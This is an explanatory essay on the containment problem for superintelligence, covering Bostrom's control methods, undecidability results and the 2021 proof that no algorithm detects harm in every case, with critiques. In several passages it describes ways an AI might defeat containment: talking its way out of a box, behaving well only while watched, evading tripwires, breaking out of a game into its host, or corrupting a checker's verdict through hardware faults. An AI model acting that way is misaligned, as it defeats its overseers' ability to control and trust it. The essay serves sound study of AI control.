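# The containment problem for superintelligence: its subproblems, and whether control can be guaranteed

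## What containment means, and the ideas from computing it uses

The containment problem is how people could stop an artificial intelligence far more capable than themselves from doing harm while still getting some use out of it. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, including scientific creativity and social skill. The definition doesn't specify a design, so a single program or a network of computers could meet it.

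For decades, people discussed containment through analogies and imagined escapes. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) states the problem mathematically. It splits containment into two subproblems, detecting whether a program will harm people and blocking it if it will. It then uses a result from the 1930s to prove that no algorithm solves the first in every case. How much this rules out depends on what "containment" and "in every case" mean, and both terms are easy to misread.

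### Containment, alignment and the general control problem

Containment means preventing an AI from affecting the world in unauthorised or harmful ways, whatever its goals. Alignment means giving an AI goals or dispositions that make it act as people intend. A contained AI may still have thoroughly hostile goals, but no means of acting on them. If people rely on alignment instead, the AI may have every means of doing damage, and their safety depends on what it would choose to do. Containment appeals to people partly because it seems not to require knowing what the AI's goals are.

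Both are responses to the general control problem, the wider question of how people can make a superintelligence act in their interests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom posed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He treated it as a principal–agent problem, the economists' name for the trouble that arises when one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act on its behalf. A sponsor who hires programmers faces the ordinary version and can use background checks and audits against it. Bostrom thought that a project whose agent is a superintelligence would need new techniques. *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reproduces a looser definition by the researcher Daniel Dewey, who describes the problem as understanding and managing the risks that such systems pose when their plans have side effects against human interests. Dewey treats separately the danger that an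 oppressive government might use an obedient superintelligence for violence. Containment in the sense above also does little about that danger, since the harm comes from the people who control the system.

Bostrom calls his question "the control problem", but Alfonseca and colleagues use the same name for the much narrower task of letting a program run if and only if it will not harm people. "Control subproblem" is a less confusing name for that task.

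Their definition of "containable" is also stricter than the everyday one. A machine is containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm *and lets it act when there is not*. A computer sealed in concrete with no cables running out is contained in the everyday sense, but it fails the strict test because the concrete blocks harmless actions along with harmful ones. The title of the 2021 paper uses the strict sense, so a reader who takes it in the everyday sense will think the result is stronger than it is.

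### Bostrom's classification of methods

Bostrom sorted the possible answers to the general control problem into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Each class contains four methods, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* and *Superintelligence 14* summarise with page references to his book.

| Class | Method | What the builders do | Main difficulty |
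|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Confine the system physically and restrict the information that leaves it | The system must affect the world somehow to be useful |
| Capability control | Incentives | Arrange its surroundings so that cooperation pays | It may not trust people to pay, or may gain more by seizing the reward |
| Capability control | Stunting | Run it on slow hardware or give it little information | Too little stunting fails, and too much leaves an ordinary program |
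| Capability control | Tripwires | Test it, perhaps without its knowledge, and shut it down at signs of danger | It may find a way around the test, or impatient staff may restart it |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write rules or values into it, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics | Nobody knows how to state the rules exactly |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give it modest goals with a narrow scope | "Small impact" needs a measure that matches human judgement |
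| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Specify a procedure by which it works out what to value | The system itself does the hardest reasoning |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start from a mind with acceptable motives, such as a human one, and enhance it | The motives may not survive the enhancement |

Containment mostly overlaps with capability control, but not exactly. Bostrom classes incentives as capability control, yet they work only on a system that cares about the reward, so whoever sets the reward has to know something about the system's goals. This is hard to reconcile with containing a system "whatever its goals". Domesticity belongs with alignment because it works through what the system wants, but it resembles containment because the system wants to stay within bounds. Bostrom thought the two approaches could naturally be combined, by putting the system in a box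 it cannot leave and also trying to build it so that it would not leave if it could.

He did not think that boxing should be the main safeguard. It is easy to add to almost any design and unlikely to make matters worse, but it makes the system less useful and may create false confidence. The notes in *Superintelligence 13* suggest that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only delay a superintelligence, so that someone else's unconfined system eventually overtakes the confined one. They add that this may be too pessimistic, because a confined system might still help its owners reach a more stable situation.

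### The idea before 2021

Proposals for controlling thinking machines are nearly as old as the computer. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning by Alan Turing, the mathematician whose work underlies most of the theory below. Turing supposed that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that even then our species should feel greatly humbled.

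The mathematician I. J. Good approached the problem through alignment. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he foresaw machines designing better machines in an "explosion" that might end in utopia or extermination, and held that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote his better-known statement from 1965, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that quotations often drop this proviso. The proviso is strange because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which works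 only if it is already cooperative.

Computer security meanwhile developed a more modest notion of containment. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson wanted to run any program so that it could not leak its customer's data. He accepted that some programs would stop working under confinement, so he guaranteed only that confined programs would not leak data, not that they would still be useful.

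In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) considered confining a superhuman intelligence and rejected the idea. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman devices with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

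This is an argument from analogy, and it works only if the masters receive advice and act on it. Its strength is that it assumes little about the prisoner beyond speed of thought. Vinge expected "strong superhumanity", meaning a mind better in kind, to be very different from a mind that is only fast. He also objected to building rules into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it an inferior product, and human competition would then favour more dangerous models.

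Research on the question became more systematic in the 2010s. In *Risks and mitigation strategies*, Stuart Armstrong examined whether boxing makes an AI safe if the AI only answers questions. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded in 2012 that people should never let an AI out of its box. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that watching how a confined superintelligence behaves is useless for deciding whether to release it, because a system capable of strategic planning has reason to behave well for as long as people are watching.

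Alfonseca and colleagues supposed that the box is perfect and that human experts can test the system inside it at no risk. They asked whether the experts could then verify, with a guarantee, that the system is harmless. If good behaviour in the box does not prove that the system would be harmless outside it, the experts must work out from the program itself what it would do there, and the theory of computation limits that kind of prediction.

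### Programs, machines and decidable questions

A program is a finite list of instructions, and its input is the data it works on. Alfonseca and colleagues write R for the program of a superintelligent machine, D for its input, which they take to be the state of the world, and R(D) for running R on D. In a present-day language model, the program is the file of learned numbers together with the code that runs it, and the input is the user's text.

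To prove things about all programs at once, mathematicians need a precise and simple model of a computer. Turing's model has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given internal state and a given symbol under the head, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, a very small Turing machine might move right when it reads a 1, and write a 1 and stop when it reads a blank. If it starts at the left end of a row of three 1s, it leaves four, so it adds one to a number. If its rule for blanks instead made it write a 1 and keep moving right, it would never stop.

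Turing machines look crude, but nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that they cannot carry out. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, says that no such procedure exists. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea. If the thesis is true, any task that no Turing machine can do is also one that no algorithm can do.

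A universal Turing machine takes a description of any Turing machine T and an input I, and produces whatever T would produce on I. Ordinary computers do the same when they run software, except that their memory is limited. Universality matters here because it lets one program take another program's text, or even its own, as data.

A decision problem is a question with a yes-or-no answer for each possible input, such as "Is this whole number prime?" A problem is decidable if a single algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input, and undecidable if no algorithm does. Primality is decidable because trial division always finishes and gives the right answer.

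A family of questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. One question on its own can't be undecidable. For example, if we ask whether a particular program will ever stop on a particular input, either an algorithm that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and an input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run forever. A general solution could settle some open questions in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A short program can check these numbers in order and stop at the first one that is not such a sum. That program halts if and only if the conjecture is false, so running a general halting checker on it once would settle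 the conjecture.

Running a program will reveal that it stops, if it does, but can't prove that it will run forever, because a program still running after a year may stop the next day. No general method can correctly determine whether every program will run forever, and the proof takes five steps.

1. Suppose there is a program H that solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program P and any input x, H always finishes, and it correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
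2. Use H to build a new program C. Given the text of a program P, C first runs H to find out what P does when its input is P's own text.
3. C then does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", C goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", C stops.
4. Now run C on its own text. If C halts on it, H must have output "halts", and in that case C loops forever. If C runs forever on it, H must have output "runs forever", and in that case C stops.
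5. Either way C both halts and does not halt, which is impossible. Everything in C apart from H is easy to write, so H cannot exist.

The construction takes any proposed halting checker and produces a specific program on which that checker fails. The checker may still be right about every program anyone cares to write. If someone adds the correct answer for C as a special case, the result is a new checker, and the same construction produces a new program that defeats it. No single program in this sequence defeats every checker.

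The theorem's proof needs unlimited memory, which real machines lack. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* configurations, so without fresh input it must either halt or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself forever. In principle, someone could therefore decide whether it halts by waiting long enough, but a single kilobyte of memory already allows about 10^2466 configurations, which makes this brute-force method impractical.

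Once mathematicians know that one problem is undecidable, they can prove that others are too, using a technique called reduction. They show that a solution to the new problem would also solve the halting problem. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, the new problem must also be undecidable.

### Rice's theorem

Reduction can show that a whole class of questions about programs is undecidable. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that this is true of every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.

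A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some do not. It is behavioural if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, counting "never gives an output" as an outcome. Two programs that agree on every input therefore either both have a behavioural property or both lack it, even if their code differs. "Accepts exactly one input", as a password checker should, is behavioural. "Has fewer than a thousand lines" is not, because it depends on the program's text, and anyone can check it by counting the lines. "Stops within five steps on a blank input" is not behavioural either, because it depends on how the program works, and anyone can check it by running the program for five steps.

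The proof reduces the halting problem to deciding a behavioural property that some program Q has and that a program which never outputs anything lacks. (If the silent program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) To find out whether a machine T halts on an input I, we write a new program that first runs T on I, discards the result, and then runs Q on its own input. If T halts on I, the new program behaves exactly like Q and has the property. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches Q, so it stays silent on every input and lacks the property. Anyone who could decide the property could therefore decide halting.

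Alfonseca and colleagues omit the word "behavioural" and state the theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. That version is false, as the line-counting example shows. The omission matters because they give "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples of properties the theorem covers. The theorem does cover harm that depends only on what the program outputs. But Bostrom worried that a boxed machine might send out radio signals by shuffling the electrons in its circuits, and harm of that sort depends on how the computation runs. Superintelligence is also a doubtful example, because a program that needs a billion years for each brilliant answer can compute the same outputs as one that needs a second, and few people would call both superintelligent.

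Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a single method that can judge all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point about halting in their 2021 paper, where they explain that the result does not mean that no program "can be predicted to halt (or not)", only that not every program can. Programmers routinely prove that a particular loop will end. Engineers also use formal verification to prove that a program meets an exact specification, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as a safety-critical use. They add that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not belong to such a class. They may be right, but this is a prediction about what people will need to build, and neither theorem supports it.

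## Splitting containment into detecting harm and blocking it

Applying the theory of computation to containment requires stating containment as a task for a program. Alfonseca and colleagues did this in a 2016 preprint and kept the same definitions in the 2021 journal version.

### The definitions

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on the state of the world D and can act on the world as a function of the output. R must also be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. The definition includes no measure of intelligence, and an ordinary laptop with a camera, a motor and a Python interpreter comes close to meeting it. The results that follow therefore concern general-purpose programs with access to the world.

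Their strict sense of "containable" requires a control strategy to let harmless actions through as well as stop harmful ones. To turn this into a computation, they define two functions, which in outline look like this:

```
Harm(R, D):
    if running R on D harms humans, return TRUE
    otherwise, return FALSE

Control(R, D):
    if Harm(R, D) returns TRUE, block the run
    otherwise, let it go ahead
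```

Computing Harm for every R and D is the harming problem, and computing Control is the control subproblem.

The definition of "containable" depends on whether there is reason to predict harm, while the definition of Control depends on whether the run would in fact harm anyone. If a harm occurs that nobody had reason to predict, the strategy has met the first standard but failed the second, which is the one the impossibility proof concerns.

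### Why blocking depends on detecting

A controller that stops harmful runs and no others has to distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones, so Control calls Harm. Once Harm returns its answer, blocking a harmful run takes one line.

Conversely, someone with a working Control but no Harm could compute Harm by submitting R and D and checking whether Control blocks the run. An algorithm for either function therefore gives an algorithm for the other, and the whole computational difficulty lies in detection. This is why Alfonseca and colleagues can argue that containment is impossible while proving a theorem only about Harm.

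The reverse argument assumes that the controller decides before the program runs. A controller could instead let the program run and stop it when it attempts something forbidden. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a technical report on filters for language models, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call the first kind of controller a guard and the second a monitor. They consider the case where harm means performing any action on a fixed list. No guard can determine for every program, from its text, whether the program will perform one of those actions. But a simple monitor can block exactly those actions if it observes every action and can stop each one. It only has to recognise the next action, so it never computes Harm. Blocking requires prior detection only if the controller must accept or reject a whole run in advance, which is how Alfonseca and colleagues define Control.

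### Whether Harm has to simulate the program

Alfonseca and colleagues also require Harm to simulate R(D) in isolation from the outside world and predict the consequences from that simulation, because checking a program must not itself hurt anyone. The Max Planck Society's announcement of the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, likewise describes an algorithm that simulates the AI first and halts it if its behaviour seems harmful.

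The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. If a checker runs the program, it should do so in isolation, but it may not need to run it at all. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to the paper from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, makes a related point about prediction. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. Anyone can tell what the program will do by reading it. Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) studies a gatekeeper that vets small programs written by an AI assistant. In his simple test language, a program is safe if its text contains no forbidden instruction, and the gatekeeper can check for this without running anything.

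Reading the code can replace simulation for many programs, but it can't always save time if the checker must be right about every program. Pérez-Acle considers checkers that must decide whether a program performs the forbidden operation within T steps. He constructs a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of whatever the checker predicted. If the checker answers early, the program still has time to do this within the limit. A checker that never errs must therefore take about as long on this program, up to a constant factor, as running it in a sandbox for the full T steps.

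The undecidability proof does not depend on simulation. It supposes that some algorithm computes Harm, by whatever method, and derives a contradiction. Yet the abstract of the 2021 paper gives the need for simulation as the reason that containment fails, and later writers have repeated this. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, describes the proof as resting on the need to simulate the AI in all possible scenarios. This is wrong in two ways, because Harm(R, D) concerns one program in one state of the world, and the proof would still hold if Harm never simulated anything.

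Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, says in the Max Planck Society announcement that a containment algorithm might inadvertently halt its own operations, and people would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI. A checker that simulates programs leaves its operators in a similar position when a program never ends, because the simulation never ends either. They could set a deadline and reject any program the checker hasn't cleared by then, but this would exclude some harmless programs.

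The requirement of isolation is hard to satisfy, because a complete simulation of R(D) amounts to running R(D) in a box. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, point out that a test of whether testing is safe may itself be dangerous. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with broad abilities at or above the human level.) If Harm works by simulation, it requires containment in the everyday sense, a box the program can't escape. Harm would also have to predict people's behavior. R(D) might output a chemical recipe or a piece of advice, and whether that hurts anyone depends on what people do with it.

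### Missed harm and needless blocking

A controller must allow a run if and only if the run does no harm, so it can err by allowing a harmful run or by blocking a harmless one. A checker is sound if it never approves a harmful program and complete if it approves every harmless one. Amer and colleagues call a complete guard "permissive" and a guard that is both sound and permissive "exact".

A controller that ignores R and D and always blocks can be written in one line, finishes immediately, and never calls Harm. It handles every program, including a hostile superintelligence. If three of a thousand submitted runs are harmful, it blocks all three but also needlessly blocks the other 997. A controller that allows everything would block nothing needlessly but miss all three harmful runs.

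A trivial algorithm can stop every harmful run by stopping all runs. The undecidability result rules out an algorithm that stops every harmful run and also allows every harmless one. As far as computation is concerned, we can therefore guarantee safety by giving up enough usefulness.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, remarking that the most secure method could make the AI useless. But they write that, in practice, people must accept, at best, "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful, without saying which kind of error. The theorem doesn't imply that some small chance of catastrophe will always remain, because all of a controller's errors may be needless blocking, but a reader could easily take the sentence that way.

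It is also doubtful that a useful controller has to allow *every* harmless program. Pérez-Acle separates the programs that a gatekeeper is obliged to admit, which he calls O, from the larger set P of all the programs it may admit. The gatekeeper does its job if the set it actually admits, A, contains all of O and nothing outside P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set lies between O and P. In his simplest example, O consists of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, and the gatekeeper can recognise these by their form. Writing such programs doesn't require a superintelligence. Undecidability shows only that A can't equal P, so it leaves open whether the programs people would want from a superintelligence fit inside some decidable set of safe programs.

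The gap between A and P is large in one sense. Amer and colleagues prove that if a generator can produce any text, and the rule about forbidden outputs is undecidable, then every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. They add that this result is about the number of blocked outputs and sets no minimum on how often a guard errs in use. The blocked outputs might be ones that hardly anybody would ask for.

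Programs that are blocked needlessly might also be important. Harm(R, D) covers only what happens if R runs. If R would have found a treatment for an epidemic, patients would die because a block-everything controller stopped it, but by this definition the controller would not have made the dangerous kind of error. Amer and colleagues argue that any assessment of safety should include needless blocking, because a filter may withhold a warning or a remedy. They then consider a guarantee that covers such losses. If any permitted output could turn out to be the one whose absence hurts someone, the guard would have to pass all of them, and no sound guard can do that when the rule is undecidable. A weaker guarantee may still be possible, because several outputs can serve the same need and the guard might only have to pass one of them.

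### Other ways to divide the problem

Babcock and colleagues wrote for engineers who must test a system they don't fully understand. They divide containment into preventing the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation and keeping the testers' observations of it accurate. Neither task is defined in terms of harm. In one of their scenarios, an AI learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score, finds bugs in the game that let it run its own code, and then breaks into the host computer to raise the score further. The engineers can tell that this system has gone beyond what it was authorised to do without asking whether it has hurt anybody. Authorisation is easier to specify than harm because developers can list in advance the channels a system may use.

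The second half of Babcock and colleagues' division is about evidence. A programmer who opens a debugger should see the computation that actually happened, the system should have no control over its own logs, and rerunning a test on the same inputs should give the same result. Alfonseca and colleagues take all of this for granted, because a function that computes Harm correctly can't, by definition, have been fooled. But Babcock and colleagues' division doesn't settle whether to release a system after the tests, which is the question Harm was meant to answer. They also grade containment as light, medium or heavy according to how much performance and convenience developers give up. An imperfect container can therefore still be worth having, whereas Control fails unless it gives the right answer on every input.

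Harm can also be split into two jobs, saying what counts as harm and foreseeing whether a program will cause it. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) separates them by distinguishing a judge from a verifier. The judge takes one input and one output and returns whether that output is acceptable. The verifier takes a whole model and determines whether the judge would approve its output on every input. Only the verifier runs into undecidability, and a designer whose model is certain to halt can do without the verifier by applying the judge to each output before release. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has written a computable judge, and they admit that defining it is the main difficulty in practice.

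Haider lists obstacles instead of dividing the task. The target is "complete control", which means fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. Against this Haider sets five constraints:

- incompleteness, because some orders contradict themselves
- indeterminacy, because nobody can fully codify human values
- incorrigibility, because a system may resist correction
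- unverifiability, because a system can't in general prove its own soundness
- incomputability, which is Alfonseca and colleagues' result

The harming problem is thus one of five items. Indeterminacy bears on what "harms" should mean in the Harm function. Incorrigibility is mostly a problem for alignment, since a boxed system can resist correction and still be contained. Complete control is more demanding than containment because it includes prediction. The block-everything controller prevents the programs it governs from doing any damage without predicting anything.

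### What the harm-and-block split leaves out

The definition of Harm uses the word "harms" without explaining it. This hardly matters for the proof, which needs only one operation that everyone agrees is harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine's language contains one. Pérez-Acle does the same and describes his forbidden operation as "a specified event, not a model of harm". Building Harm, however, would require a model of harm.

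There is no agreed model of harm. According to Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, no definition in the philosophical literature handles every example philosophers have raised, and some writers have proposed abandoning the notion. Their own definition uses a causal model, which records how some variables affect others, and a default utility, a level of wellbeing that counts as normal in the situation. Roughly, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) explains it, an event harms someone if it caused an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a program gives the last dose of a medicine to one patient, and a second patient dies for lack of it. The program harmed the second patient if the default is the health a treated patient could expect, but not if it is the health an untreated patient could expect.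 Harm(R, D) can therefore return different answers for the same program and the same state of the world, depending on the default chosen.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts causal accounts of this kind with counterfactual ones, on which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The choice of account could change which programs a controller blocks. Suppose one program is about to cut a hospital's power, which would kill patients, and a second program would cut it a moment later if the first did not. The patients would be no better off without the first program's action, so a controller using a simple counterfactual test would let it run. On a causal account, the first program can still count as the cause of the deaths.

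Harm also comes in degrees. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) notes that the proposal for the European Union's AI Act refers to "harm" or "harmful" more than 29 times and calls for weighing the severity and probability of a possible harm. Harm(R, D) returns only TRUE or FALSE, so somebody has to decide how to add up harms to different people, and at what point a slight risk of death or a mild nuisance to a million people counts as TRUE. If the threshold is zero, nearly anything a machine does in the world will exceed it, and Control will behave much like the controller that blocks everything.

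The definition of harm even affects whether the harming problem is decidable. Amer and colleagues show that an exact guard exists for a list of banned phrases, because a simple program can search any text for them. No exact guard exists for a rule about what arbitrary programs do when they run. A designer can therefore make harm easy to detect by defining it crudely, but a guard that enforces that definition exactly may still let real harm through.

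Harm evaluates one run at a time, but a working system would act repeatedly as the world changed. Several runs might each be harmless but dangerous together, for instance if each wrote one part of a malicious program. Amer and colleagues do not analyze attacks that combine permitted outputs. Harm might flag the final part, because D would by then include the earlier parts, but those would already have been released.

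Finally, the split assumes that blocking works, but real hardware may not carry out Control's instruction to stop R(D). Babcock and colleagues mention RowHammer, a fault in which repeated access to one area of memory corrupts data in a neighbouring area. Attackers have triggered it from inside a JavaScript interpreter, which is supposed to isolate the code it runs from the rest of the machine. On hardware with such a fault, the program under test could change Harm's correct answer of TRUE before Control read it.

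## The proof that no program can detect harm in every case

No algorithm can compute Harm(R, D) for every program R and input D, even if the hardware works perfectly and everyone agrees on at least one operation that harms people. Alfonseca and colleagues prove this by reduction, showing that a perfect harm detector could be used to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

### The proof

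The proof uses a piece of code called HarmHumans(), which harms people and then finishes. It goes at the end of a short program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run Turing machine T on input I
    run HarmHumans()
```

The last line runs only if T stops. Suppose T is the small machine from earlier that adds a 1 to a row of 1s. It stops after writing the extra 1, so HaltHarm then does harm. If T is the altered version that writes 1s forever, HaltHarm never reaches its last line and does no harm.

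1. Suppose that an algorithm Harm exists. Given any R and D, it always finishes, and it correctly outputs TRUE if R(D) harms people and FALSE if not.
2. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no connection to the outside world.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people on the input (T, I) if and only if it reaches HarmHumans(), which happens if and only if T halts on I.
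4. Compute Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)). The output is TRUE if T halts on I and FALSE if T runs forever.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm solves the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so Harm does not exist.

The proof only requires giving HaltHarm's text to the detector, not running it, so it doesn't matter how long T would take to run.

The argument proves slightly more than the theorem, because R is the same program throughout and only the data change. Even a checker that vets only HaltHarm, a two-line program that anyone can understand, must therefore fail on some inputs. Knowing all of a program's code isn't enough to predict what it will do if its input can be another program.

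### From the theorem to containment

The theorem concerns arbitrary programs. To connect it with superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume (Assumption 2) that the system's program R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its input D can be anything a universal machine can run, and that R's language contains at least one operation that harms people. In support, they quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine". Their corollary is that the containment problem is incomputable.

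If this means that no algorithm computes Control for every program and every input, it follows from the theorem almost immediately, because Control needs Harm. But most readers want to know about one particular system, the superintelligence that somebody has built. For that system, the argument needs these premises:

1. A checker succeeds only if it gives the right answer, in finite time, for every input the system might receive.
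2. The system has at least one harmful action available.
3. The system can simulate any Turing machine.
4. Its input can encode any Turing machine, together with any input for that machine.
5. Simulating a Turing machine harms nobody.
6. Whether a run does harm depends only on the program and its input.

Requiring a right answer every time (premise 1) is a choice of standard, and a controller that is allowed to block harmless runs does not have to meet it. A harmful action (premise 2) is easy to find for a system that controls machinery. It is less obvious for one that only prints text, because the effect of the text depends on who reads it. The ability to simulate every Turing machine (premise 3) is a normal idealisation. No physical machine has it, since some Turing machines would need more memory than exists, but ordinary computers come close enough. Encoding a Turing machine in the input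 (premise 4) is trivial, since its table of rules is text that a user could type. The other two premises are more doubtful, and the conclusion does not follow even from all six together.

### Whether the system would run any program

A robot could have a controller that simulates any Turing machine a user describes and switches on a green light if the simulation stops. No program can predict in every case whether the light will come on. The robot's language also includes a command that would make its arm strike the user, but the controller never issues that command. This robot satisfies every part of Assumption 2. Yet if the green light and the simulation are harmless, Harm returns FALSE for the robot on every input, so a one-line program can compute Harm for this robot.

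The argument also needs a premise about what the system would do with its abilities. There must be a mechanical way to turn each T and I into an input on which the system does harm if and only if T halts on I. HaltHarm meets this condition by design. A superintelligence that obeyed every instruction would meet it too, since a user could send it the text of HaltHarm and ask it to run the program. A superintelligence that would never run such a program might not. A system that can run any program won't necessarily run every program it is given, so the corollary does not establish that a given superintelligence is unpredictable in the relevant way. Whether its builders could choose a more predictable one is a separate question.

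### Whether harm belongs to a program or to a program in a world

A command to open a valve may scald someone or do nothing, depending on what is behind the valve. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for this by making D the state of the world, so they don't treat programs as harmful in themselves. But in their definition, D is the program's input and must also determine what happens next.

A real system receives only sensor readings, and the same readings may fit both a full pipe and an empty one. If D means the readings, Harm(R, D) has no definite value, because R and D do not determine whether anyone gets hurt. If D means the complete state of the world, Harm(R, D) may have a definite value, if we ignore chance. But no checker could take D as input, because a complete description of the world would have to include the checker and its copy of D.

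Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives a simpler reading of the 2021 paper, in which some strings of symbols harm people and a program is contained if it never outputs one. This makes harm easy to formalise, but it ignores the state of the world, so "open valve 4" must be either always harmful or never harmful.

Uncertainty about the world doesn't help the checker, because it adds to what the checker must work out, and the proof needs only one operation that reliably does harm in the world as it is. But the theorem is narrower than its wording suggests. It shows that no checker can always predict whether a program will reach one agreed operation, and a checker that could predict this might still be poor at recognizing harm.

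### Whether the simulated part has no outside effect

The proof relies on T harming nobody while it runs. That is true of a Turing machine as a mathematical object, but simulating T on real hardware draws power, gives off heat and shares memory with other programs. Fox describes a machine that writes a secret on its tape, erases it and then computes an innocent output. Anyone watching the tape learns the secret, although the machine never outputs it. He also mentions computations that would need a data centre the size of the earth. If merely running T can hurt someone, Harm may correctly return TRUE for a machine that never halts, so its answer no longer shows whether T halts.

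The proof can be repaired if there is some harmless way to run arbitrary Turing machines. Pérez-Acle explicitly assumes that one program can simulate another without the simulated program affecting anything outside the simulation.

This amounts to assuming a perfect box, so the proof that containment is impossible in the strict sense assumes containment in the everyday sense, at least for a machine that nobody consults. This is consistent because the box around T does not have to let anything useful out. But the theorem is hardly evidence that boxes fail to confine the machines inside them.

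### A program that does harm only if Goldbach's conjecture is false

HaltHarm may look contrived, but Pérez-Acle gives an example that needs no reference to Turing machines. It is the earlier program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, except that on finding one it does harm instead of stopping:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, 10, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes, do harm
```

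To check 10, the program tries 2 + 8, rejects it because 8 is not prime, finds 3 + 7 and moves on to 12. It does harm if and only if the conjecture is false. People have checked every even number below 4 × 10^18 without finding a counterexample. If the program checked a billion even numbers a second, someone watching it in a sandbox would see about 63 years of harmless behaviour before it reached an unchecked number.

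Pérez-Acle tested the program with time limits from ten steps to a million, and it passed every time. At the longest limit, it had examined every even number up to 2,000,004. For comparison, he wrote a program that does harm if it finds a square number of at least one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001. The test can detect harmful programs, but only those that do harm before the time limit.

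The Collatz conjecture would not serve quite as well, although he says it would. The conjecture is that if we keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, we always reach 1. A number could violate it by growing forever, and no finite search would reveal this. So a program that waits for a confirmed counterexample might stay harmless even if the conjecture were false.

Goldbach's conjecture is still open. But according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, a Chinese news report from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Primes qualify because they have one prime factor, but so do numbers like 8, which has three (2 × 2 × 2).

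In November, the mathematician Tao (2026) reported another AI proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge had used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns certain functions that govern how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians know of no way to derive Goldbach's conjecture from this hypothesis.

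The Riemann result does affect a program very similar to the Goldbach one. Mathematicians had long known how to restate the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, which the generalised one includes, as a claim that a computer can check one whole number at a time. A program could run these checks and do harm only if it found a counterexample. In October 2026, nobody could have shown that this program was harmless. Now, in December, we know that the same program is harmless.

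The Goldbach program is in the same position as that program was in October. Present mathematics cannot settle its case, but a new proof might at any time. No single case is undecidable, but the undecidability theorem shows that no finite set of proofs can settle the case of every such program.

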